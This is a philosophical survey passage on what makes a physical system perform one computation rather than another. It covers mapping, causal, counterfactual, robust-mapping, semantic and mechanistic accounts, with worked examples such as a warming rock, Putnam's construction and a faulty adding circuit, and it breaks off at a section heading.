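# Whether Physical Computation Can Be Identified Without Appeal to Content

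## What is asked when we ask what a system computes

Physical computation is the computing done by concrete systems such as pocket calculators, laptops and, on many theories of the mind, brains. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that such a system performs one computation rather than another. Some hold that the system's parts, their organisation and their functions determine this, while others hold that it also depends on what the system's states represent. The disagreement matters to every science that explains behaviour by citing a computation, because such an explanation is doubtful if nothing determines which computation took place. Vision scientists explain edge detection this way, and a growing number of researchers now explain trained neural networks the same way.

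### Three questions about a calculator

Someone types 7 + 5 into a pocket calculator and the display shows 12. We would naturally say that the calculator has computed a sum, but we can ask three different questions about it.

One question is whether a system computes at all. Almost everyone would say that a calculator does and a hurricane does not, although both pass from one state to the next in a lawful way. A meteorologist can simulate the hurricane on a computer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the fact that a program can model a system does not show that the system itself performs computations. Calculators must have some further feature that hurricanes lack.

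If we ask which computation a calculator performs, the answer is presumably addition. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020), a draft paper on how physical systems carry out computations, treats the general question as a comparison between computing systems, asking what separates those that compute the same thing from those that do not. The answer can be coarse or fine. A coarse answer gives only the function, which in mathematics is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition, for example, pairs 7 and 5 with 12. A fine answer gives the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that leads from input to output. Two calculators might agree on every sum even though one adds column by column and the other looks up answers in a stored table.

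When we ask what a system computes, we may be asking what its states stand for. The voltages behind the display stand for the number twelve and, if the user is adding up a restaurant bill, also for twelve pounds.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Jerry Fodor, who coined the slogan "no computation without representation", held that a system computes only if its states stand for something. Yet he sorted computations into kinds by the formal shape of their symbols alone, as Oron Shagrir recounts in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022). So for Fodor, what the states stand for matters to whether a system computes but not to which computation it performs. Shagrir thinks it matters to both. Michael Rescorla thinks it matters for some computations, especially those of interest to cognitive science, but not for others.

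### The terms of the dispute

The long addition algorithm taught in school is an abstract computation. It consists of rules for digits, and a mathematician can prove that these rules always give the right sum without considering how anyone physically carries them out. A calculator is a physical object. *Implementation* is the relation between the two. The calculator implements the algorithm if its physical states match the algorithm's steps in the right way. For example, when the algorithm carries a one, some circuit enters the state that corresponds to a carried one. How strict the match must be is a hard question, because under a loose enough standard almost any object matches almost any algorithm.

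*Individuation* concerns what makes a computation the one it is. A desk calculator from the 1970s and a phone app may perform the same computation even though they differ in nearly every physical respect, and whatever makes it the same computation individuates it. The word has caused some confusion because Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, uses "individuation question" only for the question of whether a system computes at all. Shagrir also uses it for the question of what makes two computing systems computationally alike or different, and most of the argument about the calculator's content concerns that question.

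A *vehicle* is the physical state that the system processes, considered apart from what it stands for. In the calculator, the vehicles are patterns of voltage. The rule for carrying depends only on one digit differing from another, so a machine could implement it with gears or relays as well as with transistors. Philosophers call this medium independence.

*Content* is what a vehicle stands for, here the number twelve or the twelve pounds. The voltages are about the number, but not the other way round. The content of a calculator's states comes from the people who design and use it. Most philosophers think the content of brain states does not depend on an outside interpreter in this way, and Shagrir allows for both kinds of content.

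Numbers are an awkward case. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, treats the number as *mathematical content* and separates it from the more specific content that a state has in its setting, such as the pounds on the bill. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* sets out and criticises her view that a computational theory includes the mathematical content but leaves out the specific content. So two people can agree on every fact about the calculator and still disagree about whether its computation depends on content, because only one of them counts numbers as content.

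### Having content and being individuated by it

Both sides can accept that computing systems usually have content. People buy calculators because the figures on the display mean something to them. The two sides disagree about whether this content is part of what makes a computation the one it is. Opponents of the semantic view think it is not, just as a number plate is no part of what makes a car a hatchback, even though every car on a public road may carry one.

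Shagrir considers a calculator whose digits 0 and 1 represent the numbers zero and one. If 0 instead stood for an apple and 1 for an orange, the calculator would seem to perform the same computation. Opponents of the semantic view take this as evidence that content plays no part in individuating the computation. Shagrir agrees about the case but rejects the conclusion. On his account, content matters because it determines which physical states count as the same computational state. Replacing numbers with fruit leaves those groupings unchanged, but other changes of content would alter them and therefore change the computation. The example refutes only the claim that *every* change of content makes a new computation, which Shagrir does not hold.

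Whether a computing process responds to content is a separate question from whether content helps to individuate the computation. The transistors in the calculator respond to voltages, and they would switch in the same way if nobody had ever used them to represent anything. It is doubtful that content therefore cannot help to individuate the computation, though some philosophers infer this. A ticket machine responds to a coin's weight and width, not to whether a mint issued it, yet being issued by a mint is part of what makes the metal disc a coin. Shagrir similarly argues that computing processes do not respond to content but that content still helps to sort them into kinds. (Others defend the semantic view by arguing that the processes do respond to content.) Shagrir argues the same way about descriptions. A circuit diagram of the calculator need not mention numbers or pounds, but content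 may still have helped to determine which of the device's many patterns the diagram should record.

### The mechanistic account and the semantic view

On the *mechanistic account*, a computing system is a set of organised parts with functions, and the function of the whole is to process vehicles by a rule that depends only on differences between portions of those vehicles. *Computation without Representation* (Piccinini 2008) argues that these functions individuate the computation and that a mechanistic explanation can specify them without mentioning content. The account has several versions. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo tie the computation to the most basic structure that the device's physical behaviour reveals, while Gualtiero Piccinini lets it vary with how the device interacts with its immediate surroundings.

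On the *semantic view*, the content of a system's states partly determines which computation it performs. Defenders disagree about whether content distinguishes computers from everything else, distinguishes kinds of computation, or both. They also disagree about which content counts, and Egan's account is hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a semantic view because it says that mathematical content individuates the vehicles, while Shagrir does not, because what the states stand for in the world plays no part in individuating them.

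Williams thinks much of the quarrel rests on a mistake. On her reading, philosophers who leave content out are explaining how a physical system comes to have a formal structure, and philosophers who bring it in are explaining how to identify the process the system carries out. These are different tasks, so both groups could be right. Her reading fits David Chalmers well, since his theory of implementation from the 1990s mentions no content and he described such a theory as only half the story. It fits Piccinini and Shagrir less well. Shagrir grants that implementation has nothing to do with content but maintains that content is needed to say which of the implemented structures is the computation. Piccinini maintains that functions without content are enough for that, so the two are giving incompatible answers to the same question.

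### Neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. The result, called the unit's *activation*, goes on to later units. *Training* typically starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the wanted ones over many examples, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, so a person can know every weight and still not know how the network arrives at its answers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, and cites Chris Olah's comparison with reverse-engineering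 a compiled computer program. When a researcher in this field reports that a network computes a sum by a certain method, the researcher means that the activations, once someone has sorted and named them suitably, go through the steps of that method. This claim goes beyond the multiplying and adding that every unit in every network does.

### Grouping, labelling, function and content

To sort and name a system's states is to make two choices, and the calculator requires them as much as the network does.

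*Grouping* is the choice of which physical states count as the same computational state. The calculator's designer might count everything under 1 volt as one state and everything over 4 volts as another. Voltage varies continuously and no two runs of a circuit are exactly alike, so no one can write a short table of the circuit's inputs and outputs without such a grouping. Some devices allow more than one. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe circuits whose voltages can be grouped in several ways, each of which yields a different table, and they find nothing in the physical behaviour that favours one table over the rest. The same choice arises for activations in a network. A researcher might treat 0.71 and 0.74 as one state of a unit or as two, or might group whole patterns across a layer instead of the values of single units.

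*Labelling* is the choice of which symbol to assign to each group. Imagine a toy adding machine with one key for every small number and one lamp for every answer. Pressing 2 and 3 lights the lamp marked 5. Now repaint the keys and lamps so that each number *x* gives way to 2 to the power *x*. The keys that read 2 and 3 now read 4 and 8, and the lamp that read 5 reads 32. No wire has moved, and the machine multiplies. The trick works for every pair of keys because

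2^*x* × 2^*y* = 2^(*x* + *y*).

The example's arithmetic comes from Papayannopoulos and colleagues, who observe that slide rules use the same fact. The user adds lengths, and the logarithmic scale printed on the rule turns the sum into a product.

It is not obvious whether the repainted machine performs a new computation. If the numerals are only marks, only the paint has changed. If they name numbers, the machine used to compute sums and now computes products, and the labelling has introduced what Egan would call mathematical content. Several philosophers, including Piccinini and Dewhurst, deny that assigning numbers to the numerals is part of a theory of the computation at all. Their position settles the case of the repainted machine but not that of rival groupings, which, as Shagrir notes, yield different tables even without numerals.

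If there is to be one right answer about what a system computes, something has to settle the grouping, and perhaps the labelling. One candidate is the system's *function*. A calculator gives off heat and clicks when someone presses a key, but it is for doing sums, and a mechanist can say that the right grouping is the one that helps the device do what it is for. This is fairly easy to apply to a calculator, which has a designer and a handbook, but harder to apply to a unit inside a trained network. Training kept the unit's weights because the network as a whole made fewer errors with them, and it is an open question whether that gives the unit a function of its own.

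*Content* is the other candidate. A defender of the semantic view can put two voltages in one group because they stand for the same thing. Egan objects in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the causal facts are sufficient, because once we have specified how a device behaves under each input voltage, nothing remains for content to resolve. Papayannopoulos and colleagues deny this, since their examples start with the full list of voltages and the rival tables still remain. Interpretability researchers often use content to name what they find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a "curve detector", a feature in a vision network named after the curves in the images that activate it. The name is useful for finding one's way around the network, but that doesn't establish that the network would be performing a different computation if the same activations stood for something else.

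## A warming rock and the limits of matching states

Function or content might determine what a system computes, but perhaps we need neither. On the simplest theory of implementation, a system performs a computation if its physical states follow one another in the same pattern as the computation's states. This standard is too permissive, because a rock lying in the sun meets it.

### The rock

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rock warms on a sunny morning from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. We compare it with an *automaton*, an abstract machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. This automaton has two states, 0 and 1, and its rules take it from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. If it starts in 0, it goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. If we count T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through the same sequence as it warms.

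On the *simple mapping account*, which goes back to papers that Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s, this is enough. A physical system S performs a computation C if and only if two conditions hold:

1. There is a mapping from the physical states of S, or from a selection or grouping of them, to the states of C.
2. For every rule of C that leads from s1 to s2, if S is in a state that counts as s1, it goes on to one that counts as s2.

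Temperature, like the calculator's voltage, varies continuously, so we read "T" as a band of temperatures. The rock meets the first condition because we have just written down the mapping. For the second, we check each rule. The rule from 0 to 1 applies at T and T+2, and the rock then warms to T+1 and T+3, which both count as 1. The rule from 1 to 0 applies at T+1, and the rock then warms to T+2, which counts as 0. The record stops at T+3, but if the rock warms further, we can let T+4 count as 0. The rock therefore meets both conditions and implements the automaton.

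The "if" in the second condition is what logicians call a *material conditional*. It is true unless, on some occasion, the first part holds and the second part fails, so it concerns only what actually happened that morning.

### Putnam's construction and Searle's wall

A rock that alternates between two states may seem harmless. But in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system open to its surroundings implements every finite automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction before criticising it. It has four steps:

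1. Choose an automaton and write out its run. Putnam's example alternates between A and B, and so has to go through ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07.
2. Consider the rock's *maximal state* at each moment, which is its physical condition in complete detail. Putnam argues that no maximal state ever recurs, because every ordinary system receives electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock.
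3. Cut the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s1 be the set of all maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no state recurs, the sets do not overlap.
4. Let *a* be the state of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let *b* be the state of being in s2, s4 or s6. Map *a* onto A and *b* onto B.

The rock now goes through *abababa*, as the automaton requires. For an automaton with ninety states and a complicated run, we would divide the time more finely and join whichever intervals fall under the same state. The rock need not get warmer. Putnam also claimed that the transitions are causal, because someone who knew the rock's state, the laws of nature and everything acting on the rock from outside could work out what it would do next.

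Automata with inputs and outputs are harder to find in a rock, and Putnam's result for them is weaker. He argued that a system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton that would give the same outputs for those inputs. Chalmers illustrates this with two machines. One outputs 0 whatever it receives, and the other tests whether the number it receives is prime, then outputs 0 either way. On Putnam's result, any system that implements the first machine also implements the second. Similarly, a calculator that adds column by column would implement the same automata as one that looks up its answers.

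John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He said the wall was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would be running every program. Paul Schweizer (2019) points out in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* that Searle offers no proof of this, though Jack Copeland later supplied one.

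Searle's main conclusion does not depend on his claim that a wall could run WordStar. He grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule that out, but he thinks a physical state would still be computational only relative to a role or interpretation that somebody assigns to it. "Computational states are not discovered within the physics," he writes, "they are assigned to the physics." He contrasts computers with carburettors. In his view, something is a carburettor because of the physical effect it produces, which limits what it can be made of, whereas something is a computer because it has states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s.

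The view that every physical system computes goes by the name of *pancomputationalism*. In its *unlimited* form, every sufficiently complex system performs a vast number of unrelated computations, or even all of them. It would then be uninformative to explain vision by a computation in the brain, since the skull would perform the same one. The *limited* form is the milder claim that every system performs at least one computation, or a few, as a matter of objective fact. There is also a version from physics, on which the universe is at bottom a computer. (Unrestricted mappings cause similar trouble for neural networks, where a recent theorem matches any network to any algorithm.)

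Appealing to content excludes the rock only if one's theory of content implies that rocks represent nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if every physical state represents something, the semantic view makes everything a computer, and that if an interpreter can make anything stand for anything, unlimited pancomputationalism follows. The mechanistic account excludes rocks because their parts are not organised to perform functions. Many philosophers have hoped to exclude the rock just by restricting the mapping between physical and computational states.

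### What the rock would have done

A *counterfactual* account of implementation requires that the rock would go to T+1 if it were at T, not only that it went from T to T+1 this morning. The rock does not meet this requirement. If we bring it to T in the evening, it may well cool. The mapping therefore fails the second condition, because the step from 0 to 1 depends on the time of day and the weather.

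Chalmers finds the same fault in Putnam's construction. The states *a* and *b* include only what the rock went through under the exact influences of those seven minutes. If a cloud had passed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither. Putnam's all-knowing observer does not help, because the observer needs to know both the rock's current state and what will act on it during the next minute. The construction also leaves out states that the automaton never visits. If the automaton has a rule from C to D but its run contains only As and Bs, C has no physical counterpart. The construction reproduces one run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a *trace*, and omits the rest of the automaton's structure.

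Some philosophers doubt that transitions which never happen should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), a reply to Chalmers, Bishop sets out to prove only that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite time. Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that blocking a currently idle connection would hardly alter anyone's conscious experience. This may be a good argument about consciousness, but it seems much weaker when applied to computation. Imagine a toy that displays 12 whichever keys we press. If we press 7 + 5, it gives the same answer as a calculator, but it hasn't added anything, because it would also have displayed 12 for 7 + 6.

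Still, the counterfactual restriction excludes less than one might expect. Chalmers imagines a system with a *clock*, a part that goes through a series of distinct states regardless of its surroundings, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Suppose an automaton's rules lead from A to B and back, and from C to D and back. With the dial at 1, odd clock readings count as A and even ones as B. With the dial at 2, odd readings count as C and even ones as D. If someone had turned the dial to 2 at an odd reading, the system would have been in C and then gone to D, as the rules specify.

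The method works for every finite automaton without input, given enough dial positions and a clock that does not run out. Chalmers accepts this result and takes it to show that such automata have almost no structure, because their states follow one another in lines that end in loops.

### Causes and dispositions

Chalmers, Ronald Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz defend a *causal* account, on which a state that maps onto 0 must cause the system to enter a state that maps onto 1. The sun, not the rock's being at T, causes the rock to reach T+1. Colin Klein prefers a *dispositional* account, on which the system must have a disposition to pass from one state to the next, as sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water. A rock at T has no disposition to get warmer.

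The causal and dispositional accounts block the same step as the counterfactual account, but for a different reason. In an oven that heats it by one degree every minute, the rock would go to T+1 if it were at T, so it counts as computing on a purely counterfactual account. It still doesn't count on the causal and dispositional accounts, because the heat comes from outside the rock.

But other rocks do meet the causal and dispositional requirements. Suppose we heat a rock in a fire and leave it to cool in a room at a steady temperature. How fast it cools depends on how hot it is, so each temperature helps to bring about the next, and a hot body in a cool room surely has a disposition to lose heat. If alternate degrees count as 0 and 1, the rock alternates between them as required until it nears room temperature. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia's general conclusion that, on counterfactual,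 causal and dispositional accounts, every physical system still performs some computation.

Schweizer objects that the causal restriction is too strict. He writes out by hand the run of a small Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and changes symbols on a tape one square at a time. Each line shows the tape after another step. He argues that although no line causes the next, the page implements the machine perfectly well, as does the copy he typed into a word processor.

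I don't think the two cases are equally strong. While Schweizer works by hand, he reads the current line to see what to write next, and a different line would have led him to write something else. Chalmers makes this point when he says that if a person carries out a program on paper, the marks still stand in the right causal relations, even though the person helps the process along. The typed copy is more like a recording, and we don't have to say that a recording computes.

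### Automata with separate parts

Adding inputs makes an automaton less trivial, because its next state can then depend on what it receives, but this does not solve the problem. Suppose a system has a dial and keeps a record of every input so far. Each history of inputs then puts the system in a different physical state, and we can map that state onto whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Chalmers concludes that the machine that always outputs 0 implements the prime tester once it has a dial and such a record. He finds this result counterintuitive and attributes it to treating each state of an automaton as a single undivided thing.

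His remedy is the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of substates, much as the state of a chessboard is a list of what stands on each square. The rules determine each new substate from the old list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a distinct region for each place in the list. The regions must also affect one another as the rules require for every combination of substates, including those that never occur.

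A very small example shows how much harder this is for the rock. Let the automaton have two places that exchange their contents at every step:

[*x*, *y*] → [*y*, *x*]

We can treat the left half of the warming rock as one place and the right half as the other, with alternate degrees counting as 0 and 1 as before. If both halves are at T, the state is [0, 0], and by the rule it should stay [0, 0]. But the sun warms both halves to T+1, which gives [1, 1]. Regrouping the temperatures does not help, because the left half would have to take its next state from the right half, and the sun warms each half more or less independently. In the original example we could treat one temperature as the whole state of the machine, but Chalmers rules this out.

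Some unwanted cases remain. Chalmers describes a system with three parts in which every part, at every step, records the previous contents of all three. Each part then carries enough information for a Putnam-style mapping to work. The records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start, and no such system could last long in our universe. Chalmers would still like to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open. Curtis Brown is less optimistic. He suggests that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to those Chalmers introduced combinatorial automata to avoid.

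The demand for distinct regions may also exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value from place to place as space becomes free, so no fixed region corresponds to that value. Yet Chalmers cannot simply drop the demand, because without it any system that implements the corresponding undivided automaton would also implement the combinatorial automaton.

Chalmers accepts a limited pancomputationalism. He says that every system implements a trivial automaton with one state, and most implement one with two, so even rocks compute something. Critics object that this treats rocks and laptops alike, when it takes engineers great effort to build something that computes reliably. A defender can answer that explanations depend on *which* computation a system performs, and that a laptop's computations differ enormously from a rock's. This answer seems reasonable, but it makes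 it even more important that there be a fact about which computation a system performs.

### Equally informative states

The restrictions so far mostly concern the transitions. One might instead object to the grouping, which puts T together with T+2 but leaves out T+1. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that states grouped together should be physically similar. Copeland objects that Putnam picks the computation first and then divides up the rock's states to fit it. Chalmers is wary of complaints about "unnatural" groupings because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule such groupings out.

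Anderson and Piccinini try to draw such a line in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), using ideas from the physics of information. Their *robust mapping account* has three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia states roughly as follows:

1. For every value of every variable in the computation, the system has physical states, belonging to its subsystems, that map onto that value.
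2. If physical states p1 and p2 map onto computational states s1 and s2, the transition from p1 to p2 maps onto the transition from s1 to s2.
3. Each physical state that maps onto a computational state is exactly as informative about the course of the computation as that computational state is.

The warming rock meets the first condition because it has temperatures for both 0 and 1. It also meets the second, because its transitions that morning match the automaton's. It fails the third because its temperature gives more information than the automaton's state. Someone who knows only that the automaton is in state 0 cannot tell whether this is the first or second 0 of the run, but a thermometer reading of T+2 shows that it is the second. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the reading provides one extra bit of information.

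The cooling rock fails in the same way, and so does the system with a clock and a dial, since the clock reading can be used to tell how far the run has gone. Anderson and Piccinini say their third condition excludes the arbitrary groupings that both limited and unlimited pancomputationalism depend on.

A chip warms up as it runs, so a complete physical description of a circuit that flips between 0 and 1 might also reveal how many times it has flipped. Presumably we should apply the condition only to the states that carry the computation, such as the voltage at a certain point, and not to the chip's temperature. Anderson and Piccinini agree that a computational description of a circuit leaves out much of its causal structure. But then we need to know which physical variables to consider before we can ask whether their states are equally informative.

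Piccinini had argued for years that computing systems are mechanisms with functions, yet the book's three conditions mention no functions. Kersten (2026), reviewing the book in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, asks whether the mechanistic account is now obsolete. Having two accounts of what makes a physical system compute would be odd if either were sufficient alone. Anderson and Piccinini regard them as compatible, and say that one can add the robust mapping account to a mechanistic or semantic account. Kersten notes that when Anderson and Piccinini discuss the mind, they add teleological function to the mapping conditions.

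The charge that Piccinini has abandoned mechanisms looks too strong, because his account still needs functions. The mapping conditions can establish that a broken calculator no longer matches addition, but not that it is supposed to add. However, functions no longer seem necessary to rule out the claim that the rock computes. A defender of the semantic view can adopt the same three conditions, so they do not favor either that view or Piccinini's.

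The book's scheme has a further grade, *strong*, for systems that an agent could use to compute. Kersten reports that ordinary digital computers reach this grade, while a mapping that meets only the first two conditions is *weak*. On the book's account, a system could compute even if nobody could ever use it.

### Several computations in one system

These restrictions largely answer Searle's claim about the wall. Whether a system would pass from one state to another, and whether its parts affect one another in a certain way, does not depend on anyone's interpretation, so a wall that lacks the right causal organisation does not run WordStar, however its molecules are described. Chalmers grants that an observer may choose among several computational descriptions of a system, but insists that each description is objectively true or false.

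This leaves open how many descriptions are true of one system. Chalmers expects several and does not see this as a problem. A computer can run two programs at once, and a brain presumably implements different automata depending on which part we consider and in how much detail. The computations in these cases are easy to relate because they belong to different parts or to different levels of detail.

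Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes harder cases. Electrical devices that satisfy Chalmers's conditions can each implement two different automata of the same complexity, using the same voltages in the same parts at the same time. Dividing the voltage range at different points yields the two automata. Godfrey-Smith's similarity requirement excludes neither, since each group is an unbroken range of voltages, whereas the rock's groups are made up of alternating degrees.

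Scheutz proposes a stricter test. We first use a physical theory, such as circuit theory, to fix the grouping, and then find the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure under that grouping. The system implements only this automaton and any others that are no more complex. Roughly, an automaton is no more complex than the full one if every system that implements the full one also implements it. Shagrir accepts this as an improvement but shows that his devices still pass. A more detailed automaton describes each device completely, and any system that implements it also implements both of the simpler ones.

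Anderson and Piccinini claim that their third condition also removes this kind of indeterminacy. The claim is convincing for the rock, where the grouping is plainly contrived, but harder to assess for Shagrir's devices, where both ways of dividing the voltages look equally natural and the device behaves lawfully under each. If only one of the two automata is the computation that such a device performs, matching states and transitions does not identify which one, even under the causal restrictions.

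## A faulty adding circuit and Piccinini's mechanistic account

A device can implement two automata at once. On Gualtiero Piccinini's view, we find out which one it computes by asking what its parts are for. A small adding circuit shows how this works and why purposes matter, since a broken circuit no longer does what it is for.

### An adder without numbers

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) describes a circuit that adds two four-digit strings. A version for two digits works the same way. It consists of wires and *logic gates*, small devices that take one or two digits and return one or two.

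A *digit* here is a physical state. Under the calculator's grouping of voltages, anything under 1 volt is a 0, anything over 4 volts is a 1, and anything in between is not a digit. Two voltages belong to the same type of digit if the gates respond to them so similarly that the difference never affects the output, and to different types if the gates can respond to them differently wherever the rule requires it. An AND gate returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it may respond the same way to 0,1 and 1,0 but must respond differently to 1,1.

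A *string* is a row of digits in a definite order. In the adder the wiring provides the order, because the right-hand digits go to one group of gates and the left-hand digits go to another. If we feed in 11 and 01, the circuit goes through these steps:

1. The right-hand digits are 1 and 1. One gate returns 1 only if its two inputs differ, so it returns 0, which becomes the right-hand digit of the output.
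2. An AND gate receives the same two digits and returns 1. This is the first carry.
3. The left-hand digits, 1 and 0, meet the carry, 1. One group of gates returns 1 if an odd number of these three digits are 1. Two of them are, so the middle digit of the output is 0.
4. Another group returns 1 if at least two of the three are 1, so the left-hand digit of the output is 1.

The output is 100. Piccinini can describe this computation without mentioning numbers, though we naturally read it as three plus one making four. In a footnote he explains that "addition" here means an operation on strings of numerals. If we labelled the voltages *a* and *b* instead, the circuit would turn *bb* and *ab* into *baa*, and he would count this as the same computation in a different notation.

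The gates explain what the adder does. No smaller computation explains what a gate does, so we have to explain it by the physics of its transistors. Piccinini therefore calls gates *primitive computing components*.

He also explains why we should group the voltages in this way. The components that handle digits settle only on voltages that count as digits, and engineers work hard to find components that do so reliably. When a memory cell changes from 0 to 1, its voltage passes through the values in between, but the timing of the circuit prevents these from affecting anything else. The grouping in the adder follows the behaviour of the parts, whereas we chose the grouping for the warming rock to fit a computation we already had in mind.

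### The broken carry

Now suppose that a fault holds the first carry at 0. The right-hand digits of 11 and 01 still give 0, but the gates for the second column receive 1, 0 and 0. An odd number of these are 1, so the middle digit is 1. Fewer than two are 1, so the left-hand digit is 0. The circuit gives 010. (A carry that arrived too late would have the same effect, which is one reason why Piccinini thinks philosophers underrate timing.)

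There are sixteen possible pairs of input strings. The fault affects only the four in which both right-hand digits are 1:

| Input strings | Working circuit | Faulty circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 01 and 01 | 010 | 000 |
| 01 and 11 | 100 | 010 |
| 11 and 01 | 100 | 010 |
| 11 and 11 | 110 | 100 |

The faulty circuit follows a rule as definite as addition. It treats each column as usual but never carries from the right-hand column. Call the function that the working circuit computes *f* and this other function *g*. An engineer who wanted *g* could build a circuit with the same causal organisation as the broken adder. Why, then, should we say that the broken adder fails to compute *f*, and not that it succeeds in computing *g*?

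The circuit's causal organisation gives us no reason to call it a faulty adder, since that organisation fits *g* perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on both the causal and the semantic accounts, a computer that malfunctions computes some other function. Content alone doesn't make the output wrong, though a defender of the semantic view might protest that the output now stands for the wrong number. If the strings stand for numbers, the circuit received three and one and displayed two. This is a mistake only if the circuit was supposed to display the sum, since two is the right answer for a circuit that computes *g*.

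For Piccinini, the circuit fails because its function is to compute *f*. He says a mechanism *miscomputes* if it is computing *f* on input *i*, *f*(*i*) is *o*1, and it outputs some *o*2 different from *o*1. Here *f*(11, 01) is 100 and the circuit outputs 010. Miscomputation is a kind of malfunction, like a heart's failure to pump. It can be caused by broken gates, flat batteries, a designer who sets the clock too fast, or a programmer who writes the wrong instruction. Piccinini also includes rounding errors and cases where a computer freezes because a program needs more memory than the computer has.

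Chris Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, thinks that this list conflates different things. A system with a flat battery isn't miscomputing, because it isn't computing. A system miscomputes when it computes one thing but should have computed another, just as it must represent something in some way to misrepresent it. On his view, the broken adder does compute *g*. What it computes depends only on how its parts are now disposed to behave, whereas what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its place in a larger system.

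Tucker's description of the broken adder seems better than Piccinini's. All the gates that still work do exactly what they would do in a circuit for *g*, and it is odd to say that a circuit is computing *f* while it follows a different rule. If Tucker is right, teleological function determines only which computation the circuit ought to perform, not which one it actually performs. This doesn't help the semantic view, because he doesn't appeal to content to identify either computation. But he must then find the right grouping of voltages in the circuit's dispositions alone.

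### What the account requires

In *Physical Computation* (2015), the best-known version of his account, Piccinini holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose teleological function is to manipulate a medium-independent vehicle according to a rule.

The adder is a *functional mechanism* because its parts have jobs within the whole: the gates process digits, the battery supplies energy and the case protects the other parts. A planetary system is not a mechanism in this sense, because nothing organises the planets to do a job. It also has no inputs that enter it, stay for a while and leave. The planets' starting positions do not pass through the system, even if we call them inputs.

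In 2007 Piccinini stayed neutral about what gives a part its teleological function. He later adopted his own account, summarised in *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), on which teleological functions are causal contributions to the goals of organisms. A heart contributes by pumping, and an adder contributes to its user's goals by returning the right strings. Piccinini explains these contributions by current causal powers, so ordinary causal facts make claims about functions true.

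This is awkward for the broken adder, which currently has no power to carry. The natural reply is that functions belong to types. Piccinini noted in 2007 that biologists ascribe functions to types of organ and engineers to types of artefact. Other adders of the same type do carry. A function can also depend on a device's surroundings, and *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* uses this dependence to answer Shagrir's cases without appealing to representation.

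A *vehicle* is a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change inside it and leave it. A *rule* is a map from inputs, and perhaps internal states, to outputs. The system does not have to contain a statement of the rule, but the rule must be general and the output must depend on the input. These requirements exclude a genuinely random digit generator, because no rule specifies which digit comes next. They also exclude some automatic looms, which follow a program but perform the same operations whatever material goes in.

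*Medium independence* requires the rule to be sensitive only to certain differences between parts of the vehicle, here differences in voltage and not in the colour or temperature of the wires. This is a stronger condition than *multiple realisability*, which requires only that different mechanisms could do the same job. Piccinini's example is the corkscrew, which can be built to work in several ways but always has to work on corks and bottles. Digestion is medium-dependent too, since it consists of particular chemical changes to particular kinds of molecule. It also mixes the food together, so the order of the bites hardly matters, unlike the order of the digits in a string. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some recent authors prefer the term "medium-flexible", presumably because not every material will do.

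The type of vehicle determines the kind of computation. A system that processes strings of discrete states in a way that depends on their order performs digital computation. One that can integrate continuous variables, among other operations, performs analog computation, and one that processes qubits performs quantum computation.

Piccinini's 2007 account covered only digital computation, which excluded analog computers. He included most artificial neural networks, arguing that people read the input and output units only when their activations are close to certain standard values, so the activations can count as digits. In 2011 he and Andrea Scarantino introduced a broader notion of *generic computation*, and by 2015 Piccinini held that all neural networks compute, some of them non-digitally.

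In 2007 Piccinini also thought that typical networks do not break down into simpler computations the way an adder breaks down into gates. Interpretability researchers now claim to find simpler computations inside trained networks, though on his account the parts they identify would also need to have functions.

Piccinini's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021) repeats an argument, which he first developed with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation. Neurons communicate in *spikes*, which are brief changes in voltage. The rate and timing of spikes matter, whereas in a string of digits only the number, types and order of the digits matter. Piccinini infers that psychologists cannot simply posit whichever computations would best explain behaviour, because the brain might not perform computations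 of that kind.

### Two arguments for leaving content out

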